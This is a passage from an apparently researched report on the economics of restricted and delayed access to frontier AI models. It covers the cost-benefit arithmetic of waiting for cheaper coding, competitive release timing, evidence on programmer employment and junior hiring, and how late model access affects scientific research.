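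Access to the newest models is wider than in spring 2026 but has more conditions than in 2025. Under the current terms, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, scores differently only on tasks where its safeguards take effect. On a test of scientific research, for example, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. A programmer who does no security work therefore loses very little by using Fable.

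Security specialists now need approval to use the advanced cyber abilities of Claude Opus 5.5 and the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5. The limits have therefore spread to cheaper models, although more organisations can apply to have them lifted. By default, Mythos users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, so companies with strict confidentiality rules may be unable to use the model.

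Public access to the newest models has also become less dependable. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose its controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, so a company that relies on one of these models needs a backup.

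## What are a few months of earlier access worth?

Firms rarely gain by waiting for AI coding to get cheaper. If the price of a given coding ability falls tenfold a year, waiting three months cuts a job's token bill by 44%, but tokens are a small part of what most programming costs, and useful software often earns more in three months than the wait would save. Early access is worth most when it produces something that still has value after competitors get the same model, such as a repaired security flaw. AI companies also lose money when a release is late, but how much depends on whether their rivals face the same delay.

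### What a three-month wait saves

Suppose a job costs C today and the price of the ability it needs falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the job costs C × g^(−t), so waiting saves

C × (1 − g^(−t))

Waiting three months to run a $100,000 job saves $43,800 if g is 10 and $33,100 if g is 5. At the much slower 40% annual decline in Zhu's price index, it saves $12,000.

By waiting, however, the firm loses whatever the finished software would have earned in the meantime. Waiting three months and starting now are equally good if the software would earn $14,600 a month at g = 10, or $11,000 a month at g = 5. If it would earn more, starting now is better.

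A shorter wait might be better, because the price falls fastest in dollars at the start. At g = 10, the cost of the $100,000 job falls at a rate of $19,200 a month at first and $10,800 a month after three months. The best time to start is when this rate has fallen to the monthly benefit of having the software. Waiting therefore makes sense only if a month's benefit is less than ln(g)/12 of the token bill, which is 19% at g = 10, 13% at g = 5 and 4% at Zhu's rate.

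Sometimes a delay only postpones the benefits. If people will use a program for five years from the day it is ready, finishing it three months late moves all five years of use back by three months. With total benefits of $500,000 and interest at 10% a year, that costs about $12,000. But if the software is for a single tax season, users never get the benefits they would have had in those months.

The same arithmetic applies to a firm that has to wait because a model's release is restricted. If the $100,000 job would have earned the firm $20,000 a month, a three-month wait costs $60,000 in lost income but saves $43,800, for a net loss of $16,200. At Roodman and Bye's rate for newly reached scores, 66% a quarter, the wait would save $66,000, leaving the firm $6,000 ahead.

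### Astronomers on the virtues of slacking

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore’s Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, solved a similar problem for large scientific calculations. They assumed that the computing power a fixed sum can buy doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law. A team can buy a computer now, or wait and buy a faster one. If the calculation would take r months on today's machine, the doubling time is d and the team waits w months, the total time until it finishes is

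T(w) = w + r × 2^(−w/d)

A calculation that takes 40 months on today's machine takes about 15 on one bought 25 months later. Gottbrath and colleagues suggest that a team could therefore take the first two years off and finish at almost the same time. Waiting ten months before buying is faster than either, at about 37 months in total.

Each extra month of waiting adds a month to the total, but it also shortens the calculation by a fraction (ln 2)/d of its remaining length. These effects balance when the calculation would take d/ln 2 months on the newest machine, so the best wait is

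w = (d / ln 2) × ln(r × ln 2 / d)

This is positive only if r is greater than d/ln 2, which is 26 months when d is 18. A calculation shorter than that should start at once. One that would take 41.2 months should start after a year, and will finish about three months sooner than if it had started immediately.

AI prices have been falling much faster than Moore's law implies, which lowers the threshold. If a fixed budget buys g times as much work each year, the threshold, d/ln 2, is 12/ln(g) months. The table applies the formula to a job that would take 12 months if it started today.

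| Fall in price per year | Shortest job worth delaying | Best wait for the 12-month job | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% (Moore's law) | 26 months | none | 12 months |
| 40% (Zhu) | 23 months | none | 12 months |
| 5-fold | 7.5 months | 3.5 months | 11.0 months |
| 10-fold | 5.2 months | 4.3 months | 9.6 months |
| 13-fold | 4.7 months | 4.4 months | 9.1 months |

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same reasoning to training AI models. If hardware alone improved, a training run longer than about 3.6 years would do worse than one that started later on better chips. Also accounting for better software and growing budgets cuts the limit to six and a half months.

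### Why coding rarely fits the formula

Unlike the astronomers' team, which has to keep the computer it bought, a programming team can switch to a cheaper model partway through a job. Suppose a team spends $10,000 a month on a job that would need $120,000 of tokens at today's prices, and prices fall steadily by a factor of ten each year. If the team waits 4.3 months and then sticks with one model, it finishes after 9.6 months and spends $52,000. If it starts now and always uses the cheapest model that is good enough, it finishes after 6.2 months and spends $62,000. Waiting saves $10,000 but delivers the software more than three months later.

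Renting also lets a team do a lot of work at once. Sevilla and colleagues point out that developers who rent hardware have a strong incentive to wait until shortly before the deadline, then train on many more chips for a short time. A team could run a coding job the same way if it splits into thousands of independent tasks. Most programming can't be split like this, because each step depends on the results of the previous one.

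Prices also fall in steps. OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, launched at half the price of GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners*. A buyer might halve the bill by waiting a week, or wait two months and save nothing. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* makes a similar objection to the training calculation, since new chips arrive in jumps and most training runs are too short to overlap with a chip release. The formulas work as averages over many purchases but are a poor guide to timing a single purchase.

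Another difference is that people learn to use the tools by using them. The gains that He and colleagues measured took months to build up, perhaps partly because developers were learning. A firm that delays its first project therefore also delays whatever its staff would have learned from it.

Most importantly, cheaper tokens don't make people's time cheaper. In the earlier example of a merged change that cost $60, only $10 was for tokens. A $100,000 project with the same proportions would include $16,700 of tokens, so waiting three months at g = 10 would save $7,300. Later models may also save some human time by succeeding more often, but nobody can predict which month's model will do so on a given code base.

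### Which projects should wait?

The table works out the best wait for five invented projects. It assumes that prices fall smoothly and that waiting saves only tokens.

| Project | Token bill | Benefit per month | Best wait at g = 5 | Best wait at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug that annoys customers | $10 | $100 | none | none |
| Add a feature that a customer will pay for | $2,000 | $10,000 | none | none |
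| Build a large internal reporting tool | $100,000 | $15,000 | none | 1.3 months |
| Write tests for code that rarely changes | $50,000 | $1,000 | 14 months | 12 months |
| Rewrite a working system in a newer language | $400,000 | $5,000 | 18 months | 14 months |

Small repairs should start immediately, since delaying one with a $10 token bill makes sense only if the repair is worth less than $2 a month. The rewrite should wait. At g = 10, waiting 14 months reduces its token bill to about $26,000. The firm loses $71,000 in benefits over that time but ends up about $300,000 better off than if it had started at once.

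Waiting therefore suits large, mechanical jobs that nobody needs soon and that tests can check with little human help. If the old system has a serious security flaw, or its supplier will stop supporting it in six months, an early rewrite is worth much more and the firm shouldn't wait. A firm can also convert a small part of the system now to find out where the instructions are unclear, and leave the rest for later. It would then learn most of what it would from converting the whole system, at a small share of the cost.

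### Leads that last and leads that fade

In all these sums, a month's delay costs only a month's income. The actual cost can be higher if an early start produces something that competitors can't quickly copy once they have the same model.

Simply having a better model gives a firm a temporary advantage. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months. *Model release exhaustion* finds that large advances on the Artificial Analysis index have come roughly every three and a half months, so a three-month head start is worth about one such advance. A firm that uses the time to write ordinary features more cheaply keeps the money it saves, but its advantage ends when competitors get an equally good model.

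Security is the clearest case for early access, because a fix that users have installed still protects them after attackers get a comparable model.

Customers are a less certain source of lasting advantage. A firm with early access can build products and working practices around a model before its competitors have tried it. PitchBook argues that a rival with a better model can't easily replace Claude Code, because companies have built it into their systems for testing and releasing software. The prospectus that Anthropic published in October offers some support. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that for every $100 a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the group was now spending about $900, even after accounting for those who left or cut back.

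That figure is better evidence of rapid growth than of loyalty, since the same customers may have increased their spending with Anthropic's rivals too. The prospectus also warns that many of the largest clients have no long-term contract and could stop buying, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. He thinks the main reason was that its models had become less impressive next to OpenAI's, though revenue still rose 45% in three months. Customers seem to stay for a while, but new spending goes to the company with the better model.

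For firms that use AI to write software, the evidence is thinner and less encouraging. The extra apps that Demirer and colleagues counted did not increase total use, so releasing more software early doesn't guarantee users. If a product attracts users, the firm collects data on what they do and where the product fails. A later competitor with the same model lacks that data, but the advantage lasts only as long as the users stay.

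In research, early access could produce a lead that grows. Suppose a tool makes research 1.5 times as fast and one laboratory gets it three months before another. In those three months, the first laboratory does what would have taken 4.5 months without the tool, while the second does three months' work. Once both have the tool, the gap stays at 1.5 months' work, which the second could close in a month if the first stopped working. The gap widens only if the extra work brings the first laboratory its next tool sooner. Anthropic is betting that this will happen. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

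Followers can narrow the gap by copying ideas, but copying takes time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new model would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader moved further ahead. It argues that copying is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, by contrast, predicts that competition between model makers will stay intense, so most of the value will go to hardware suppliers and to the organisations that put models to work. In those organisations, the main obstacle is how people work rather than the technology. If that's right, an early user's most lasting gain is experience in reorganising its work, which a firm can start to build with a model already on general sale.

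### Does every week of delay hurt the AI companies?

In late June 2026, when the US government was restricting new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Dean Ball argued in a post that delaying releases threatens the business of building models. Companies spend enormous sums on training and earn much of it back in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He wrote that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" for recovering those costs.

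Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) announced the appointment on June 18 and gave July 6 as his start date, so he made the argument after accepting the job but before starting it. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that his new team would help shape OpenAI's policy on frontier AI. His interest in the outcome is a reason to check the argument against financial data.

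*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates what OpenAI's products earned during the four months when GPT-5 was its flagship. Revenue was about $6 billion and the computing power to serve users cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At that rate of profit, it would have needed about ten months to earn the money back, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

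Ball is therefore right that the window is short. GPT-5's was too short to recover its development costs, although some of that research will also have helped later models. Its gross profit was about $110 million a week, so losing a week would have cost roughly 2% of the $5 billion. The sums are larger now. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, but a late release puts only part of that at risk because customers keep paying for the older models.

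A delay also shortens the window only if the window still closes on the original date. If every company has to wait a month, rivals overtake the new model a month later too. That June, Ball himself assumed that the whole American industry was "effectively frozen" from new public releases, in a comment quoted in *The Once and Future Fable 4*. He agreed that development was continuing and might even speed up. A delayed model would then have less time on sale before its successor was ready, but the company would have the successor to sell. Developers abroad were not frozen, so they could still shorten the window. His argument is strongest when an order affects a single company, as when Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for 19 days.

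Even then, the company's loss differs from the public's. If a customer buys a rival's model instead, the profit moves from one company to another, and the customer loses only the difference in quality between the two models. Fierce competition makes a delay expensive for the developer, but it also gives customers a close substitute.

Ball also argued that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies the government approves. That is a good argument against restricting models permanently, but a much weaker one against a delay of a few weeks, after which the company can sell to everyone.

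### A race to release too soon

The same rewards can also push companies to release a model before it is ready. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two companies that each choose when to release. A company that releases at time t earns

e^(−kt) × v(t) × s

The first term discounts later income at a rate k. The model's value to customers, v, rises with development time, but more and more slowly. The company that releases first gets a market share, s, of more than one half. Each company would like to keep improving its model, but each gains by releasing just before the other, so both release early.

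In Qi's example, the first company to release gets 70% of the market. Both companies release at time 0.38, when their models have reached 32% of the highest possible quality. A company without a rival would wait until 2.40. The best time for society is later still, at 2.64 and 93% of the highest quality, because that calculation also counts the harm an unfinished model does to others. The units of time are arbitrary, so the example can't be used to work out how many weeks too early real companies release.

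The result depends heavily on how large a share the first company gets. If it gets 55% instead of 70%, the same equations give a release time of 1.05 and 65% of the highest quality. Qi assumes that each company releases only once and that the first keeps its larger share forever, which doesn't fit well with a market where the best model can lose its lead in two weeks.

Qi also assumes that more development always makes a model less harmful. That is reasonable for faults such as wrong answers or weak safeguards. But the government and Anthropic restricted the Mythos models for being so good at finding security flaws, and more development could make that danger worse.

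Qi concludes that the best remedy is a minimum quality standard, which removes the reward for releasing an unfinished model. Qi argues that a compulsory waiting period for review would give the public worse models if companies had to freeze a model once they declared it finished, because both companies would declare their models finished earlier. Qi adds that this wouldn't happen if companies could keep improving their models during the review.

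But the harmful effect doesn't follow from Qi's own equations. A waiting period that applies to both companies lowers the value of every possible finishing date by the same percentage, so it gives neither a reason to finish earlier. They would finish the same models on the same dates as they would without the wait, but release them later. Users would go without the models during the review, and would benefit only if it found faults that the companies then had to fix.

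## What happens to programmers' jobs when coding gets cheaper?

The number of programmers in the United States is still growing, though more slowly than before 2022, and employers have cut back mainly on hiring beginners. The best evidence suggests that AI caused part of that cutback, but a wider slump in technology hiring, which began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, probably caused at least as much.

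### How much more software would people buy?

Whether programmers gain or lose depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Suppose labour is the only cost of software and AI halves the hours per program. The price then halves, people buy 2^e times as many programs, and each takes half the work, so employment changes by a factor of

2^e × ½ = 2^(e−1)

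| e | Programs sold | Programmers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | down 29% |
| 1 | 2 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | up 41% |

Labour is never the only cost, which makes the outlook worse for programmers. If their pay is half the price of a program and the other costs stay the same, halving the hours they spend on it lowers the price by only a quarter. Employment then avoids falling only if e, the price elasticity of demand, is at least 2.4.

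There is little direct evidence on e. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, calculates that US software output has grown by about 9.3% a year, while output per developer rose 150% between 2003 and 2025, or 4.3% a year. If prices fell in line with productivity and nothing else affected demand, e would be just over 2. But smartphones, cloud computing and rising incomes would have increased demand even if prices had stayed the same, so e is probably lower.

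Programmer employment could also fall. Bessen points to textiles, where machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth during the 19th century. Cloth became so cheap, and people bought so much more of it, that employment grew for decades. By the mid-20th century, people had enough clothes that further price cuts no longer brought in many new orders. Software may be far from that point. In IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard*, Asher Bantock of the venture capital firm SignalFire says engineers have an endless backlog to move on to when they get faster.

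AI can also destroy demand for a particular product. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) gives the examples of Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other questions. Both laid off staff after people began asking chatbots instead.

### Growth has slowed, but not stopped

Bessen counts 2.5 million US software developers in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, covers a broader group of "coders", who hold about 3.7% of US jobs. Their number grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out and by about 1% a year afterwards.

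Some of that slowdown could have come from slower growth in the industries that employ coders. To check, Crane and Soto calculated how coder employment would have grown if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders on its staff. Relative to this benchmark, growth still slowed by about three percentage points a year, so something specific to coders changed around 2022. AI is an obvious candidate, but the method can't distinguish its effect from that of firms correcting for having hired too many programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the study leaves out self-employed coders, so the real slowdown may be smaller.

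US job postings for software development have started to recover. Indeed's index of these postings peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to 61.1 in May 2025 and reached 78.1 in October 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). But senior roles made up 71% of the growth in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, according to UA.News' *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI*.

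The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, from about 1.72 million to 1.89 million, according to Expansión's *Hay más empleos para programadores, pero la IA complica el camino* (2026) ("There are more jobs for programmers, but AI complicates the path"). The bureau expects a 7% fall in the number of "computer programmers", a separate category for people who mostly write code to someone else's specification. A large change in what AI can do would quickly make these forecasts obsolete.

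Layoff announcements are a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' jobs. US employers cited AI for 121,401 planned job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, a fifth of the total, but that figure covers every industry, and employers choose which reason to give. The monthly figure also fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, though AI did not become less capable in that time.

### Fewer jobs for workers aged 22 to 25

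*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most discussed evidence on young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms, and sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

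The 19% covers all exposed occupations, including customer service. Financial Express' *AI is eating entry-level tech jobs* reports that the same research found a fall of nearly 20% for software developers alone between late 2022 and July 2025. News reports often repeat this older figure as current, or date the fall from 2024.

Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell because firms hired fewer of them. Those already in these jobs left or lost them less often than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, while jobs in which people mostly use it to help them work held up better.

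ADP's customers are not typical of the economy. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13% in the ADP data but 2% in a large census survey, where it could have been due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23% in the ADP data and 21% in the survey. Many programmers work in those industries, so the ADP figures are probably a better guide to their situation than to the economy as a whole.

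### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. A change to Section 174 of the US tax code also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development immediately from 2022, which made programmers more expensive to employ.

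Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, make the strongest case for interest rates as the explanation. Using unemployment benefit claims, they find that unemployment risk in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. This risk closely tracks the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and once they account for that rate, ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing further.

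But unemployment claims are a poor way to detect a hiring freeze, since graduates who never got a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied LinkedIn profiles, and found that graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, a decline that also began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed jobs were already in decline, but reply that by November 2022 this had only reversed a pandemic boom, and that the decline then continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling. Their result hardly changes when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, although their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

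Adjusting for education has a much larger effect, cutting the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 18% to 9%. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

To test whether over-hiring and the tax change explained the job losses, Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped technology firms and then computer occupations from the data. The gap barely changed, so neither explanation can account for the losses in other exposed jobs. But because the test excludes programmers, over-hiring and taxes could still explain a good part of their losses.

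A general slowdown would also hurt beginners, even without AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes an argument from other research that some apparent entry-level job losses come from such a slowdown. When firms stop hiring, people who already have jobs keep them, while recent graduates have trouble finding work.

### What happened at firms that bought Copilot

Comparing similar firms that got AI at different times avoids many of these problems, provided the firms did not choose the timing to suit their hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code with GitHub. Each firm had a contract review whose date was set before GitHub launched the business version of Copilot in January 2023. The review brought together the firm's lawyers, security staff and buyers, so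 it was an easy time to add Copilot. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs.

A year after the review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot, and their monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6% lower, a statistically significant difference. The review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, so the effect at those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced quarterly hiring there by 29%, but the size of this effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise.

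Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on hiring, which counts against the idea that firms simply reset their budgets at review time. The later reviews also had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which a general hiring freeze would have reduced.

The fall was concentrated among beginners in jobs that are mostly coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while firms hired as many experienced ones as before. Junior hiring did not fall in technical roles with less coding, such as cybersecurity. Departures did not rise, and total technical staff was 1.6% lower after a year, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and Stratton likewise found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted AI.

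Raymond and Dillon also find that the wider slump accounts for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022. Their data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed lines and answered questions, so the effect of today's coding agents may be larger. The people these firms didn't hire may have found work elsewhere, which would make the effect on the whole economy smaller. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but a finding that Copilot reduces hiring is unlikely to help sell it to programmers.

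### Why beginners lose first

Raymond and Dillon use a simple identity to show how a firm can need more of one group and fewer of another. The labour a firm needs from a group of workers is

L = m × T / a

where T is the firm's total software work, m is the group's share of it and a is how much work each person completes. Suppose AI leads a firm to take on 20% more work and makes everyone 30% more productive. If juniors' share of the work stays at 30%, the firm needs 8% fewer of them. If seniors start giving small jobs to an agent and the juniors' share falls to 20%, the firm needs 38% fewer juniors and 5% more seniors.

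Firms have traditionally given beginners small jobs. The Base64 repair described earlier would have suited a new employee, because someone had already found the fault and explained it. Firms can now give that work to an agent that costs a few hundred dollars a month instead of to a person on a salary.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, more easily than tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Someone who has run a payment system for ten years, for example, may know that a customer's bank sometimes sends the same message twice, even if nobody has written it down. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a loose correlation between occupations.

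Experiments have often found that AI helps novices most on individual tasks, but over longer periods it may help experienced programmers more. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) used a program that recognises AI-written code to study the work of 170,000 developers on GitHub, and found that experienced programmers got nearly all the gains. Even if AI makes juniors much faster, they may not become more attractive to employers, who may have less work for them to do.

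When code is plentiful, the work that remains scarce gains value. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software engineering as a sandwich, with writing code in the middle, between deciding what to build and delivering it. In *Programming Deflation*, programmer Kent Beck similarly expects value to move to understanding systems, fitting their parts together and exercising judgement.

Specifying a medium-sized feature for an AI tool takes 45 to 90 minutes, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, and checking each suggestion takes a senior developer about four minutes, or two hours a day for 30 suggestions. Someone also has to keep the software running and answer for its failures. An AI agent can help with this work, but it can't be held responsible. If a shop's new checkout charges customers twice, the shop needs a person who can switch it off, find out who is owed money and explain to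 the bank what happened.

Employers seem to be hiring for these skills. At the firms in the Copilot study, newly hired experienced engineers had about 1.3 more years of experience than before and were more likely to have a postgraduate degree.

### Where will the next senior engineers come from?

Students have noticed the shortage of first jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, and by 18.4% over two years, according to Rembert's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. Graduate enrolment fell by 27.1% over the same two years, though a drop in foreign students may explain part of that. The figures are preliminary and come from 46% of the institutions that report, as Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026) notes.

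The fall follows a boom. The number of recent US graduates in computer science and computer engineering tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024, and 7.1% of them are unemployed, according to The Korea Times' *As coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026). Even without AI, many would have struggled to find jobs once hiring slowed. Smaller classes will ease competition for jobs, but most students who start in 2026 will graduate around 2030, when the market may look very different.

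Hiring fewer beginners today also means having fewer experienced engineers later. Suppose an industry has 100,000 senior engineers. Each year 4,000 retire, and 4,000 juniors who have finished five years of training replace them. If firms cut junior hiring by 40%, the number of seniors stays the same for five years, then falls by 1,600 a year. Ten years after the cut, the industry has 8,000 (8%) fewer seniors. Once firms notice the shortage, they need another five years to train replacements.

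Individual firms have little reason to train junior programmers, because training takes senior engineers' time and a competitor can hire the junior away as soon as he or she becomes productive. That was true before AI, but juniors used to make up for part of that time by doing the small jobs. In South Korea, large technology companies have stopped their traditional practice of recruiting beginners in groups, and entry-level positions made up only 4.4% of IT job postings, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). The paper notes that nobody has established how much of this is due to AI.

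The Austrian newspaper Heute raises a related worry, that beginners accept plausible answers from AI because they have not yet learned to recognise bad ones. If so, the juniors who do get hired may learn less from their work than earlier juniors did.

The outcome could be milder. A shortage of senior programmers would raise their pay, which would make training more worthwhile and attract students back. Firms can also give juniors work to help them learn, as hospitals do with new doctors, and Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, urges companies to invest in young staff for this reason. Or AI may improve so quickly that the industry needs fewer seniors by 2036, which would solve the shortage but wouldn't help people now hoping for a career in programming. A firm that stops training juniors is relying on AI to improve that quickly, and if it doesn't, the firm will have systems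 that few people understand.

Some beginners are starting their own companies. SignalFire found that graduates of the 20 leading US computer science programmes were twice as likely to be founders in 2025 as in 2022. For some, this may have been a second choice, because large technology companies now hire 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019.

### Software by people who are not programmers

Cheaper coding makes it worthwhile to write programs that nobody would have paid for before. For example, a hypothetical clinic might want a program to send appointment reminders, which would save its receptionist five hours a month, worth $150. Hiring a programmer for 100 hours at $60 an hour would cost $6,000, which the clinic would need more than three years to earn back. If the manager can build the program with a coding agent in ten hours, at a cost of $350 including the subscription, it pays for itself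 in ten weeks.

No programmer loses work in this case, because the clinic would never have spent $6,000. But a clinic that cancels a subscription to commercial reminder software does reduce its makers' income. Software written by non-programmers complicates the elasticity formula, which assumes that programmers write all of it. With e at 1.5, halving the hours per program raises employment by 41%, but that gain disappears if non-programmers write 29% of the new total. Demand for software could therefore boom while the number of programming jobs falls. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats even the size of the boom as an open question.

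How much of this home-made software lasts depends on upkeep. If the clinic's calendar provider keeps changing its system and the manager spends three hours a month on repairs, the monthly saving drops from $150 to $60. If the manager leaves, nobody may be able to repair it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) therefore recommends measuring whether people continue to use and maintain such programs, instead of counting new ones. It also warns that AI tools draw on free open-source code, whose maintainers may get less feedback and reward when agents rather than people use their work.

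Small firms that want more than a reminder program may hire someone. Jack Zemke, a computer science student at Tulane University, had applied for hundreds of jobs without success when an employee of a civil engineering firm approached him at a conference. The firm wanted someone to show it what to do with AI, and he worked there for a year before moving to a start-up. Universities told The Korea Times that such employers increasingly hire their graduates. These jobs would be largely missing from the main studies of young workers, because few firms in the ADP data have fewer than ten employees and the average firm in the Copilot study has more than 8,000.

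## What does late access cost scientific and medical research?

Getting a better AI model three months late usually delays scientific results by a few weeks at most, because laboratories keep working while they wait and the model speeds up only part of their work. For a new medicine, the delay may be close to zero, since much of its development is experiments and trials that AI has hardly shortened so far. Delay does the most harm when a treatment or tool already works and only has to reach patients.

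### From a late tool to a late result

Suppose a project needs W weeks of work at its present pace, and a new model would make that work S times as fast. With the model from the start, the project takes W/S weeks. If the model arrives D weeks late, the team works at the old pace for D weeks and does the rest at the new pace, so it finishes after D + (W − D)/S weeks. The difference between the two is the delay:

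D + (W − D)/S − W/S = D × (1 − 1/S)

W cancels out, so every project longer than the wait loses the same amount of time. For example, a model that doubles the pace cuts a 104-week project to 52 weeks. If the model comes 13 weeks late, the project takes 58.5 weeks. It loses 6.5 weeks rather than 13 because the team did 13 weeks of work at the ordinary pace while waiting.

S depends on how much of the work the model speeds up. If the model makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the delay is D × f × (1 − 1/s), by the partial speed-up formula used earlier for software. The table shows this delay for a 13-week wait.

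| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 50% | 3.3 weeks | 5.9 weeks | 6.5 weeks |
| 90% | 5.9 weeks | 10.5 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

These figures compare the new model with no AI, but most scientists who wait already have an older model. If the older model speeds up half the work fivefold and the new one speeds up that same half tenfold, a project that takes 100 weeks without AI takes 60 with the older model and 55 with the new one. Waiting 13 weeks for the new model then delays the project by about one week, rather than the six weeks it would if the scientists had no AI while they waited.

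The loss can also be larger than the formula predicts. If only the new model can do an essential step and the team has nothing else to do, the project loses all 13 weeks. A small delay can also become a long one when the work depends on a fixed date. For example, an ecologist whose equipment is ready two weeks late can miss a breeding season and have to wait a year for the next.

### How much faster does AI make research?

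Codreanu and colleagues (2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. The scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. If that means they do 40 hours' work in 33, going without AI for 13 weeks would set them back by 7/40 of that time, or about 2.3 weeks. If they lacked only the newest model, the delay would be shorter.

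OpenAI's own survey of 251 scientists gives higher figures, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) ("580,000 messages reveal the secrets of scientists' use of ChatGPT, with surprising results"). Respondents thought ChatGPT made research tasks nearly twice as fast and that coding would take about three times as long without it. But these estimates are for particular tasks, not all of a scientist's work. If coding takes up a fifth of a scientist's time and ChatGPT makes it three times as fast, a scientist who waits 13 weeks for access loses about 1.7 weeks of working time.

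Both surveys rely on scientists' estimates of their own time, which can be wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. OpenAI's participants chose to join its programme for academics, so they were probably keener on AI than most. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting the AI's answers.

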